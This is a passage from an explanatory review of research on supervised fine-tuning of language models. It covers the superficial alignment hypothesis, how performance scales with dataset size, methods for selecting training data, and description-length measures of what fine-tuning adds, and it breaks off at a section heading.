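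Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues present these results as evidence against the claim that it comes "entirely" from pretraining, but a hundred news items aren't enough to refute the original claim. Fine-tuning can also damage recall. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models answered factual questions from memory best after 240 training examples, and that adding more often made them significantly worse. The case that more data keeps helping is much stronger for reasoning than for facts.

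### Towards a million examples

Ten thousand examples is now a small dataset. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used up to 1.2 million worked solutions in maths, code and science, all written by a stronger reasoning model. Training on them raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned, from 8% to 53% on the AIME 2025 maths competition. Scores on most benchmarks were still rising at around a million examples. Scores on two easier maths tests had begun to level off, and those on a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam didn't improve with more data.

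The 1.2 million solutions cover far fewer problems, because the team sampled sixteen answers to each question. Whether such repetition helps seems to depend on the task. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of another model carrying out software and command-line tasks. Scores stalled when they went from 31,600 recordings to 100,000 by recording more attempts at the same tasks. They then used a language model to rewrite 997 of the task descriptions into more than 21,000 versions. With these included, the same increase in recordings added 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 5 points on a test of command-line work.

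The rewritten descriptions contained no new underlying problems, so the gain looks more like practice than new knowledge, although the model also saw new demonstrations of how to solve those problems. On similar bug-fixing tasks, *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that success rose from 6.2% with no fine-tuning examples to 57.8% with 60,000, and that the gains flattened after 48,000. If a thousand examples were enough for this kind of work, these gains would have flattened much earlier.

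### Why judges and benchmarks disagree

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and compared it with the model they had trained on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA model got 14.7% of the GSM8K problems right and the maths model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24%. It evidently rewarded a chatty explanation even when the answer was wrong. On the multi-step questions, however, it preferred the more accurate model, so an LLM judge doesn't always overlook correctness.

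Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, found a similar split on general instruction data. They fine-tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on either LIMA's thousand examples or one of two "Instruct" datasets with 56,000 to 59,000 examples. The Instruct data includes short factual questions, reading comprehension and, for the larger model, maths problems. They tested every model on 34 benchmarks and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

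GPT-4 preferred the LIMA version of MPT-30B to the Instruct version 60.7% of the time, and the LIMA version of MPT-7B 54.7% of the time. But the Instruct versions scored higher on the benchmarks at both sizes. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, which GPT-4 is known to favour.

A random 1,000 of the Instruct examples brought MPT-30B to the same benchmark performance as all 56,200, and a random 5,000 did the same for MPT-7B. The difference in results between the Instruct and LIMA models therefore came from the kind of example rather than the size of the dataset. The Instruct data resembled the benchmarks and the LIMA data resembled the prompts on which GPT-4 judged the models, although GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models on prompts from the Instruct test set.

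Mixing the two kinds of data gave good results on both measures. For MPT-30B, the team combined the LIMA data with 1,000 Instruct examples. The resulting model nearly matched the full Instruct model on the benchmarks and did much better with GPT-4 as the judge. It also had better benchmark scores than the LIMA-only model, though GPT-4 preferred it to that model slightly less than half the time (46.7%). For MPT-7B, the team used 5,000 Instruct examples in the mixture, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the LIMA-only one 65.1% of the time. The team trained each model only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

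The best evidence for each view thus comes from its own measure of performance. When a judge responds mostly to presentation, as in *LIMA*'s own test of quantity, scores soon have little room to improve, whereas scores on tests that require a correct multi-step solution have much more. *LIMIT* reports that benchmark scores can also level off early, probably because many of its benchmarks ask for a short answer or a choice between options.

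### A thousand models under one protocol

Studies of dataset size are hard to compare because they usually differ in their base models, training settings and tests. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, 2025) addressed this with 1,070 training runs under common procedures. They used twelve base models of about 7 billion parameters and ten datasets, and tested the resulting models on twelve benchmarks covering maths, code, knowledge, exams and chat.

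Training on about 1,000 examples from LIMA improved scores less than training on about the same number from Alpaca or UltraChat, two datasets generated by language models. In Zhou and colleagues' study, crowd workers had preferred the LIMA model to one trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. So the advantage of LIMA's careful curation didn't extend to a broader set of tests.

That result weakens the case for LIMA, but the comparison of dataset sizes also gives reason to doubt that more data helps. Harada and colleagues trained three of the base models on both 1,000 and 20,000 examples from each dataset, and the larger sets did not consistently produce higher accuracy. This seems to contradict the power law. The most likely explanation is that Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested on the same task, while Harada and colleagues tested every model on all the tasks. Training on 20,000 maths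 problems can improve a model's maths without improving its average accuracy across tasks.

The study also found that datasets with lower perplexity for the base model, meaning text the model already found fairly predictable, tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity predicted gains better than the similarity between the training data and the test did. Fine-tuning only on English data also produced gains on Chinese and Japanese exam questions that closely tracked the gains on the English version. Both findings fit the view that fine-tuning draws on abilities the base model already has. Performance gains also tracked weight changes in the middle layers most closely, although the largest changes were in the upper layers, and this result is harder to interpret. These findings are all correlations, and with only ten datasets, perplexity could be a proxy for some other property of the data.

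### More examples or more training

Another problem with most scaling experiments is that a model given more examples usually also gets more training. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on every dataset for three passes. With their batch sizes, moving from 100 to 7,500 maths examples raised the number of parameter updates from 150 to about 1,400.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of more data from the effect of more training by fixing the number of updates. They fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on long worked solutions and tested it on competition maths and graduate-level science. Training on 1,600 examples 32 times gave an average accuracy of 39%, while training on 51,200 examples once gave 17%. One reason for the gap is that the model finished only 24% of its answers within the length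 limit after a single pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes.

New examples still helped when the demonstrations were good. With sixteen passes over solutions from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With a much weaker teacher, the same increase in examples raised it only from 20.6% to 20.8%. So some of the improvement that people attribute to new data in scaling curves probably comes from extra training, which a developer could get by repeating the old data.

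### Elicitation that isn't superficial

Lambert takes a position between the two camps in his Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025). He thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score his team raised from 35 to 48 without redoing most of the pretraining.

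This sounds like the superficial alignment hypothesis, and Lambert treats the two as the same theory, though he also calls the hypothesis wrong. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations. But he disagrees with readers who conclude that post-training is a matter of style and that a small dataset is therefore enough. Those chat gains often fail to carry over to harder tasks, and training a model to reason at length before answering changes much more than its tone.

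Lambert largely accepts the hypothesis about where abilities come from but rejects the corollary that alignment is mostly style and needs little data.

Lambert considers the objection that large datasets teach specific skills. For example, OpenMathInstruct 2, a maths dataset, kept improving models up to 14 million examples. He replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can reach higher scores than millions of demonstrations. He concedes that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data.

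His argument relies heavily on that default. He also counts midtraining as post-training, and midtraining can involve 100 billion tokens of selected text. It is much less plausible that training on that scale only brings out what a model already knows.

### What continued gains can show

A supporter of the hypothesis can accept every rising curve above and still deny that fine-tuning created an ability. The model may already have been able to produce a correct solution once in a hundred attempts, and training it to do so every time may take many examples.

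Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 7,500 maths examples, sampled 256 answers to each test problem, and measured pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct.

| Test | Correct on one attempt, 7,500 examples | At least one correct in 256, 7,500 examples | Correct on one attempt, largest dataset |
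|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.5% | 97.7% | 82.6% (960,000 examples) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7.9% | 72.0% | 40.6% (480,000 examples) |

As Li and colleagues added data, accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing while pass@256 stayed roughly flat. They conclude that the extra examples made the model more reliable but hardly changed its upper limit. They found that each step of a solution became more dependable, and small improvements per step compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a six-step solution 53% of the time, compared with 83% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time.

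But pass@256 is a generous measure of ability. A model that solves a problem on only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. The measure also checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess or a faulty argument that reaches the right number counts as a success. Critics can reasonably say that a student who gets a problem wrong 99 times in 100 can't do it yet, and that people would normally call going from 1% to 80% learning.

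Part of the dispute is therefore about what "ability" means. The rest is empirical, but rising scores can't settle it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a model with a hidden ability and a model without the ability can look identical before fine-tuning, and that both can become more accurate with more data. The paper proposes measuring how much information a model absorbs in training to help tell the two cases apart.

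The reply also doesn't show that fine-tuning never creates abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. If so, the effect should show up on problems that a model fails on every attempt. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 28% of the competition problems were of this kind, and hundreds of thousands of further examples did little to reduce that share.

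## The view that the choice of examples matters more than their number

Scaling curves don't account for differences between the examples in a dataset. In any large collection, some answers are wrong, many prompts nearly repeat each other, and some examples have little to do with what users will ask. Supporters of a third view think developers should worry less about how many examples they train on than about which ones. The LIMA team chose its thousand examples by hand. Most later work instead uses a program that scores every example in a pool and keeps a small share.

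A selected subset has to train a better model than a random subset of the same size to show that the choice of examples matters. A selected tenth of a dataset may train a better model than the whole, but a random tenth might have done just as well.

### Scoring examples one at a time

The most obvious method is to have an LLM rate the examples. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 answers in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5, then fine-tuned LLaMA models on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on the full dataset and those of models trained on 9,000 random examples. When three human readers voted on 160 prompts, the 13B model trained on the filtered data beat the full-data model 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times.

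The full set still gave better results on MMLU (40.9 against 38.8 for the 7B model). The filter scored each example separately, so it couldn't account for how many of each kind would remain. It removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of examples overall, and the filtered 7B model showed no advantage in coding.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, noticed another weakness: ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it rates them separately. For their method, DEITA, they had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 prompts five times, making it more complex each time, and then score all six versions together. They trained a small model to predict these complexity scores, then repeated the process with answers of increasing quality to train a second model that predicts quality scores. DEITA multiplies the two scores, sorts the pool by the product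 and works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one already taken.

Liu and colleagues used DEITA to select 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. LLaMA 13B scored 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on these examples, compared with 5.84 after training on a random 6,000. Selecting examples by having ChatGPT rate each one separately, as Chen and colleagues had done, gave 5.61, although Liu and colleagues could afford to rate only 50,000 of the examples this way.

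Other scores come from the language model itself. **Perplexity** is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that gives every token of an answer a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Selecting the examples with the highest perplexity can pick out the answers the model has most to learn from, but it can also pick out typing errors, wrong answers and arbitrary one-word replies, because these are hard to predict too. Liu and colleagues found that the high-perplexity examples in their pools typically had very short responses, and training on them gave an MT-Bench score of only 4.06.

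**Instruction-following difficulty** (IFD) tries to separate a hard task from an unpredictable answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it is

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token, with the prompt in view on top and without it below. Suppose the answer "Canberra" has a loss of 8 on its own and 0.4 after a question about Australia's capital. Its IFD is 0.05, because the question makes the answer easy to predict. A poem about autumn might have a loss of 3.0 on its own and 2.7 after the request for it, which gives 0.9. The method keeps examples with high values, on the theory that the model hasn't yet learned to use such prompts. Unfortunately, an answer that has nothing to do with its question also gets a value close to 1.

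### Matching examples to a task

Another group of methods starts with a few sample queries and answers from the task the developers care about, and looks for examples that resemble them.

LESS compares gradients to estimate whether training on a candidate example would reduce the loss on a query. As Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, it computes the parameter update that each candidate would cause and measures its cosine similarity to the gradient for each query. A similarity of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. To keep the computation manageable, LESS uses the gradients of a small set of added parameters and compresses them. It then averages the similarity over several points in training.

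RDS+, which Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compares hidden states, the vectors that a model computes for each token. It averages the vectors from the last layer, weighting each token in proportion to its position, so the weights in a three-token text are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens count for more because their vectors can reflect all the tokens before them. RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between each candidate's average and each query's.

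Both methods score each candidate separately against each query, and a round-robin algorithm uses these scores to select the dataset. Suppose the target is arithmetic word problems, there are two sample queries, and the dataset can hold four examples.

| Candidate | Similarity to a query about a shopping bill | Similarity to a query about a train journey |
|---|---|---|
| A: cost and length of a taxi ride | 0.90 | 0.62 |
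| B: splitting a restaurant bill | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| C: price after a discount | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| D: speed of a cyclist | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| E: arrival time of a flight | 0.20 | 0.55 |

1. For the shopping query, the algorithm takes the closest candidate, A, and removes it from the pool.
2. For the train query, A would have been closest, but it has gone, so the algorithm takes D.
3. Back at the shopping query, it takes B.
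4. For the train query, it takes E, and the budget is spent.

Picking the four candidates most similar to either query would have selected A, B, C and D, only one of which is purely about travel. Nayak and colleagues tested that simpler rule with LESS, and it consistently did worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks. They suspect that it picks examples that help with only some of the queries.

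### Small subsets that beat the full pool

Han and Huang (2026) make the strongest recent claim for pruning in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*. They score an example by how much it helps as a demonstration in the prompt. For each candidate, they find related examples, group them into clusters and take the most complex prompt from each cluster as a probe. They then measure how much each probe's IFD (here a ratio of perplexities) falls when the candidate precedes it. They give more weight to improvements on less similar probes and skip near-duplicates in the final selection.

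Han and Huang kept 10% of two datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each. An LLM judge compared these models' responses with those of models trained on the full data. The models trained on 10% won more often than they lost, by a margin of 17% to 31% of the prompts. They also mostly scored higher on tests with right answers. With Alpaca-GPT4, the Llama model's score on GSM8K rose from 47.5 to 55.2, but with WizardLM it fell from 55.4 to 52.8. On Alpaca-GPT4, the advantage over full-data training peaked when about 15% of the data was kept, then declined.

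These results show that the full datasets contained a lot of material that did no good. They are weaker evidence for the selection method, because the main comparison has no random subset. Four rival methods, including IFD and DEITA, also beat the full data with 10% of it, even though they choose quite different examples. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by how much each example helps with others, without weighting, shared 10% of their members, as expected by chance. Since such different subsets all beat the full data, a random tenth might too.

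Han and Huang did compare their selection with a random subset in a smaller test on medical questions, using 30% of the data. Their selection scored higher in all six comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin (46.0 against 29.5 for the Llama model on one medical exam), but the full dataset beat their selection in three of the six.

Elsewhere, the apparent benefit of selection disappeared in the same comparison with random examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples for how well structured the reasoning was, and predicted that the best quarter would beat a random quarter by more than 2 points. The selected quarter scored 69.5, the random quarter 69.0 and the whole pool 69.5. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that random subsets also did about as well as the full pool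 for three small base models, averaging 18.8, 39.4 and 45.0 on reasoning tests, against 17.9, 38.8 and 45.4 for the full pool. The best single method varied with the task and the size of the model, but an automatic search for a good combination of methods gave the highest reasoning average for all three models.

### Choosing answers the model already finds likely

GRAPE, a method from Zhang, Dai and Peng's *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), does outperform random selection. It keeps the prompts fixed, collects responses to each from several sources, and keeps the one the base model assigns the highest probability.

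Zhang and colleagues applied it to about 350,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 data that had at least two different responses. The table gives average scores on chat, knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding tests.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest response to each prompt (GRAPE) | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random response to each prompt | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
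| Least likely response to each prompt | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All responses to these prompts | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| All available data | 1.58 million | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

The first three rows rank in the same order for every model, and training on the likeliest responses also beat training on 4.5 times as much data. In a separate experiment on reasoning problems, the team compared GRAPE's choices with responses written entirely by Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model they drew on. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 after training on GRAPE's choices and 38.8 after training on the stronger model's responses. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was nearly 14 points.

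This is some evidence against the idea that developers should look for examples the model finds hard. It fits better with the finding by Harada and colleagues that datasets with low perplexity tend to produce larger gains, and with the view that fine-tuning mostly draws on what the base model can already do. But when Zhang and colleagues trained base models on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, performance dropped sharply, from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which they attribute to a loss of variety. Likely answers seem to help when they come from a varied set of good ones, and the model's own output doesn't provide that variety.

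### Nine methods and 5.8 million examples

Most selection studies choose about 10,000 examples from a pool of one or two hundred thousand, while developers choose from millions. Ivison and colleagues therefore collected the full versions of the datasets that the Allen Institute for AI had trimmed to train Tülu 2, an earlier model. This gave them 5.8 million different examples, from which they also drew a smaller pool of 200,000.

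They compared nine ways of choosing 10,000 examples. Two were random: one sampled the pool as it stood, and the other took equal numbers from each source dataset where it could. Two used perplexity, one taking the examples with the highest values and the other taking those in the middle. Two used off-the-shelf embedding models (programs that turn a text into a vector) to find examples similar to the sample queries. The others were IFD, LESS and RDS+. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and tested it on seven tasks: general knowledge, grade-school maths, hard reasoning, questions in many languages, coding, reading comprehension and chat.

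| Method | Uses sample queries | Average, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | yes | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | yes | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Embeddings (NV) | yes | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| LESS | yes | 44.2 | too costly to run |
| Random, balanced | no | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random, unbalanced | no | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | no | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | no | 38.7 | 35.8 |
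| Highest perplexity | no | 34.2 | 30.4 |

With either pool, every scoring method that ignored the target task did worse than both kinds of random selection. On the large pool, IFD scored more than 5 points below balanced random selection and highest perplexity more than 10 below, while RDS+ scored more than 9 above. The random scores are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, but gaps this large are unlikely to be noise.

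### Why a larger pool can make selection worse

A larger pool contains more good examples, so a good selection method should do at least as well with it. Several methods did worse. Middle perplexity and the NV embeddings dropped by about a point or less, no more than balanced random selection did, which probably means little. IFD dropped by 2.9 points and highest perplexity by 3.8.

The likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but the top 0.17% of the large one. Suppose that 1% of the answers are garbled and that these have the highest perplexity. The pool of 200,000 would then contain 2,000 garbled answers, which would fill a fifth of the selection, while the pool of 5.8 million would contain 58,000, enough to fill all of it. Any score that tracks usefulness only loosely will have this problem, because its errors are concentrated among the most extreme values.

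Ivison and colleagues also found that perplexity and IFD over-selected from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and FLAN, a collection of language tasks. They use this to explain why the IFD model scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, against 29.0 for balanced random selection, while the highest-perplexity model scored 2.5. On reading comprehension, however, the IFD model scored 46.6, against 78.0 for balanced random selection.

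Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, think the main problem with picking difficult examples is that they cover too narrow a range of the data. They clustered training data by hidden state and measured how far each selection's spread across the clusters differed from that of the full dataset. Random subsets always matched the full dataset most closely. Selections that differed more from it trained less accurate models, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Part of that correlation may reflect subset size, since larger subsets cover more of the data and also train better models.

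Their results on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3 are more direct. OLMo 2 7B scored 11.5 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, when fine-tuned on the 1% of examples with the highest perplexity, and 47.4 when fine-tuned on a random 1%. At 5%, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, which fits the idea that the examples at the very top of the perplexity ranking are the worst.

Pandia and colleagues then selected for coverage alone, by grouping the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one at random from each. With 5% of the data, this matched or slightly beat the full 50,000 examples on BBH and MMLU, but not on coding. A quarter of the data scored 40.2 on coding when selected for coverage and 37.5 when selected at random, compared with 45.9 for the full set. Choosing the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one did not improve the results.

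### Relevance to a target

RDS+ selects examples that resemble its queries, which Ivison and colleagues took from the same benchmarks as the test questions, though not from the test questions themselves. Its success therefore doesn't prove that it finds generally better examples. They also selected a separate 10,000 examples for each task and trained a separate model on each selection, so the average of 50.5 is across seven specialised models. For maths, RDS+ had only eight sample problems as queries, but the examples it selected raised the GSM8K score to 33.9, from 16.5 with balanced random selection. A larger pool helps such a method because it contains more close matches to the queries.

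The advantage shrinks when one model has to serve every task. Ivison and colleagues built a single dataset of 326,000 examples by round-robin selection across the seven tasks. Training on it gave an average score of 50.9, almost the same as training on all 5.8 million examples. Balanced random selection gave 47.5, and the Tülu 2 team's hand-built mixture gave 49.5. Round-robin selection mattered here too. When they averaged the similarities across tasks instead, the score fell to 47.9, apparently because maths examples had higher similarities than chat examples and crowded them out.

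The clearest evidence that RDS+ selects for relevance rather than general quality is that its results can depend heavily on the queries. With queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts from chatbot users, in place of the benchmark ones, RDS+ still averaged 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool, which could suggest that it picks out generally good data. But on the Tülu 3 pool with Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 67.3 with Arena Hard queries, far below its 76.1 with benchmark queries and the 74.7 of balanced random selection. The Arena Hard selection had the best chat score of all, 84.5, but one of the worst in reading comprehension, 66.3 against 87.4 for balanced random selection.

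Even among methods that use queries, the ranking seems unstable. Nayak and colleagues found that LESS did best on three of five tasks when they selected from Tülu 2 data. When they selected from Dolci Instruct, the Olmo 3 team's instruction data, RDS+ and an embedding model matched or beat it. LESS most reliably found examples that lowered the loss on the queries, but a lower loss often did not lead to a higher score.

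They also found that random selection catches up as the number of selected examples grows. This has to happen eventually, because the best matches run out and both methods select the same examples once they take the whole pool. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the advantage over random selection. The main term of this limit shrinks as $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the number of examples selected and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the method compares them. With the 8,192 dimensions they used, going from 500 examples to 10,000 shrinks this term by only about 0.04%. The theorem is therefore consistent with the narrowing they observed but hardly explains it, unless the data varies along far fewer dimensions, which they consider possible.

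### What selection costs

A developer who skips selection can use the saved compute to train on more data. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, and that processing a token without training takes $2N$. By their formulas, scoring an example with RDS+ takes a third as much compute as training on it for two passes. Scoring it with LESS, which needs gradients at three points in training, takes one and a half times as much as those two passes, so running LESS on the whole pool would have taken more compute than training on it.

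For small selections, the computation that even RDS+ requires is hard to justify. Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million takes as much computation as training on about 1.9 million random ones. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ became worth the extra computation at around 326,000 selected examples, when training makes up a larger share of the total. Processing the 4.8 million examples of the Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours on one high-end GPU (or the equivalent), while training on 10,000 examples took half an hour.

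Selection takes less computation when the hidden states of a pool are reused, which is possible for any number of later tasks because only the queries change. A smaller model can also do the scoring. Selections by a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average of 61.9 across eight trained models, compared with 63.0 for Llama 2 7B and 62.4 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Nayak and colleagues report that models with as few as 135 million parameters can select examples for larger ones with LESS.

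Selecting examples this way saves little of the work of writing answers, because most of these scores require the finished answer. When Ivison and colleagues gave RDS+ only the prompts, its average on the small pool fell from 46.4 to 43.2, about a point above balanced random selection. DEITA's complexity score is a partial exception because it needs only the prompt, and selecting on it alone raised the MT-Bench score from 5.84 to 6.27.

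## How much information fine-tuning adds, and what it changes inside a model

The number of examples in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. Ten thousand solutions to nearly identical problems may teach a model very little, while a single instruction to answer in German changes every later reply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure fine-tuning in bits, as the length of the shortest program that makes a given model good at a task.

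### The shortest program for a task

In their framework, a task consists of possible inputs with their probabilities, possible outputs, and a rule $\mathcal{S}$ that scores each output. In grade-school maths, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ on a task $T$ is its average over the inputs:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{S}(x, P(x))\big]$$

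The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

This extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The shortest program that reaches 90% accuracy on grade-school maths is presumably enormous, because it has to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate.

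Now suppose that the program can also read the weights $\theta$ of a language model, and that these don't count towards its length. It then needs only whatever gets the model to do the task. The shortest such program has length $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, and the saving is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

If a task took 10 billion bits without the model and 10,000 bits with it, the model would supply all but a millionth of the information.

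Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many complex tasks of practical interest need only a short program once the program can use a pretrained model. This version avoids having to define "knowledge", "capability" or "format", but "many" and "short" are still vague, and so is how high the score should be. The team found no principled threshold, so they plotted program length against score instead. Two people could accept the same curve and still disagree about whether a megabyte is short.

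### Turning data, adapters and prompts into programs

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. The team therefore built programs in several ways and measured them, which gives an upper bound, since a shorter program might exist. They counted the Python script and any data it carries, but not the software libraries it uses. Each kind of program corresponds to one kind of evidence that people cite for the hypothesis:

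- **Data.** The program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **Adapters.** The program stores the trained values of a small set of added parameters, usually at 16 bits each.
- **Prompts.** The program stores a few worked examples, sometimes with a description of the task as in URIAL, and puts them before each question.

Stored text takes up less space if the program uses the model to compress it. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model assigns probability $p$. A token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits, and one with probability 0.001 takes about 10. If the model assigns probability 0.99 to each of 95 tokens in a 100-token solution and 0.001 to each of the other five, the solution takes about 51 bits, compared with roughly 3,200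 as plain text.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* uses an example to explain why this works for training data. Alice has a set of prompts and answers, Bob has only the prompts, and both start with identical copies of a model. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. Bob decodes it, both train their copies on it, and they repeat this for each remaining answer. At the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent any weights. Answers that the model already predicts well take almost no bits to send.

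The total still includes everything unpredictable about the answers, such as an arbitrary choice between "so" and "therefore". The paper's own measure, excess description length, removes this by subtracting what the trained model would still need to encode the same number of new answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode each answer just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number needed to encode a new answer after training. If the answers are 1,000 coin flips, encoding them takes 1,000 bits and each new flip still takes 1 bit, so the excess is zero. If they follow a yes-or-no rule that the model learns after 20 guesses, the excess is about 20 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't subtract this way, so their data programs include bits for arbitrary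 wording as well as skill.

### What short programs achieved

They tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7B and 32B Olmo 3 models. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows rules such as avoiding commas. They mostly used each base model from the end of its first training stage, so the Olmo 3 models had not yet been trained on the instruction data in their midtraining.

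Without adaptation, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Programs this short were mostly prompts. The scripts alone take at least 2,080 bits, which leaves at most about 2,300 for stored examples. For translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

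Further gains require much longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, and even the longest programs barely improved on that. For Olmo 3 7B, the best GSM8K score required about 5 million bits and the best IFEval score about 25 million. SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only at about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

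That last figure is about the size of all SmolLM3's parameters at 16 bits each, so the program amounts to a new copy of the model. The figure is probably a very loose upper bound, because a program that stored the maths training set and repeated the same training should end up with the same weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the size of that set as about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, so this program would be more than a thousand times shorter.

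Post-training changed the curves. For the post-trained models, making the program longer than about $10^4$ bits hardly affected the score. The team concludes that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it reachable with a short program.

The second half of that conclusion calls for caution. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both had GSM8K and IFEval training data in their post-training mix, which the team acknowledges could explain part of the effect. They ran two further tasks, including translation, to separate out the influence of that data. The comparison also seems to include midtraining, which for SmolLM3 meant another 3.2 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 reached 82.8% on GSM8K after post-training, while no program built on the base model got past 58.4%, so post-training did more than shorten the program needed for a given score. A shorter or higher-scoring program for the base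 model might exist, but the experiment gives no evidence of either.

### Rising scores and short programs

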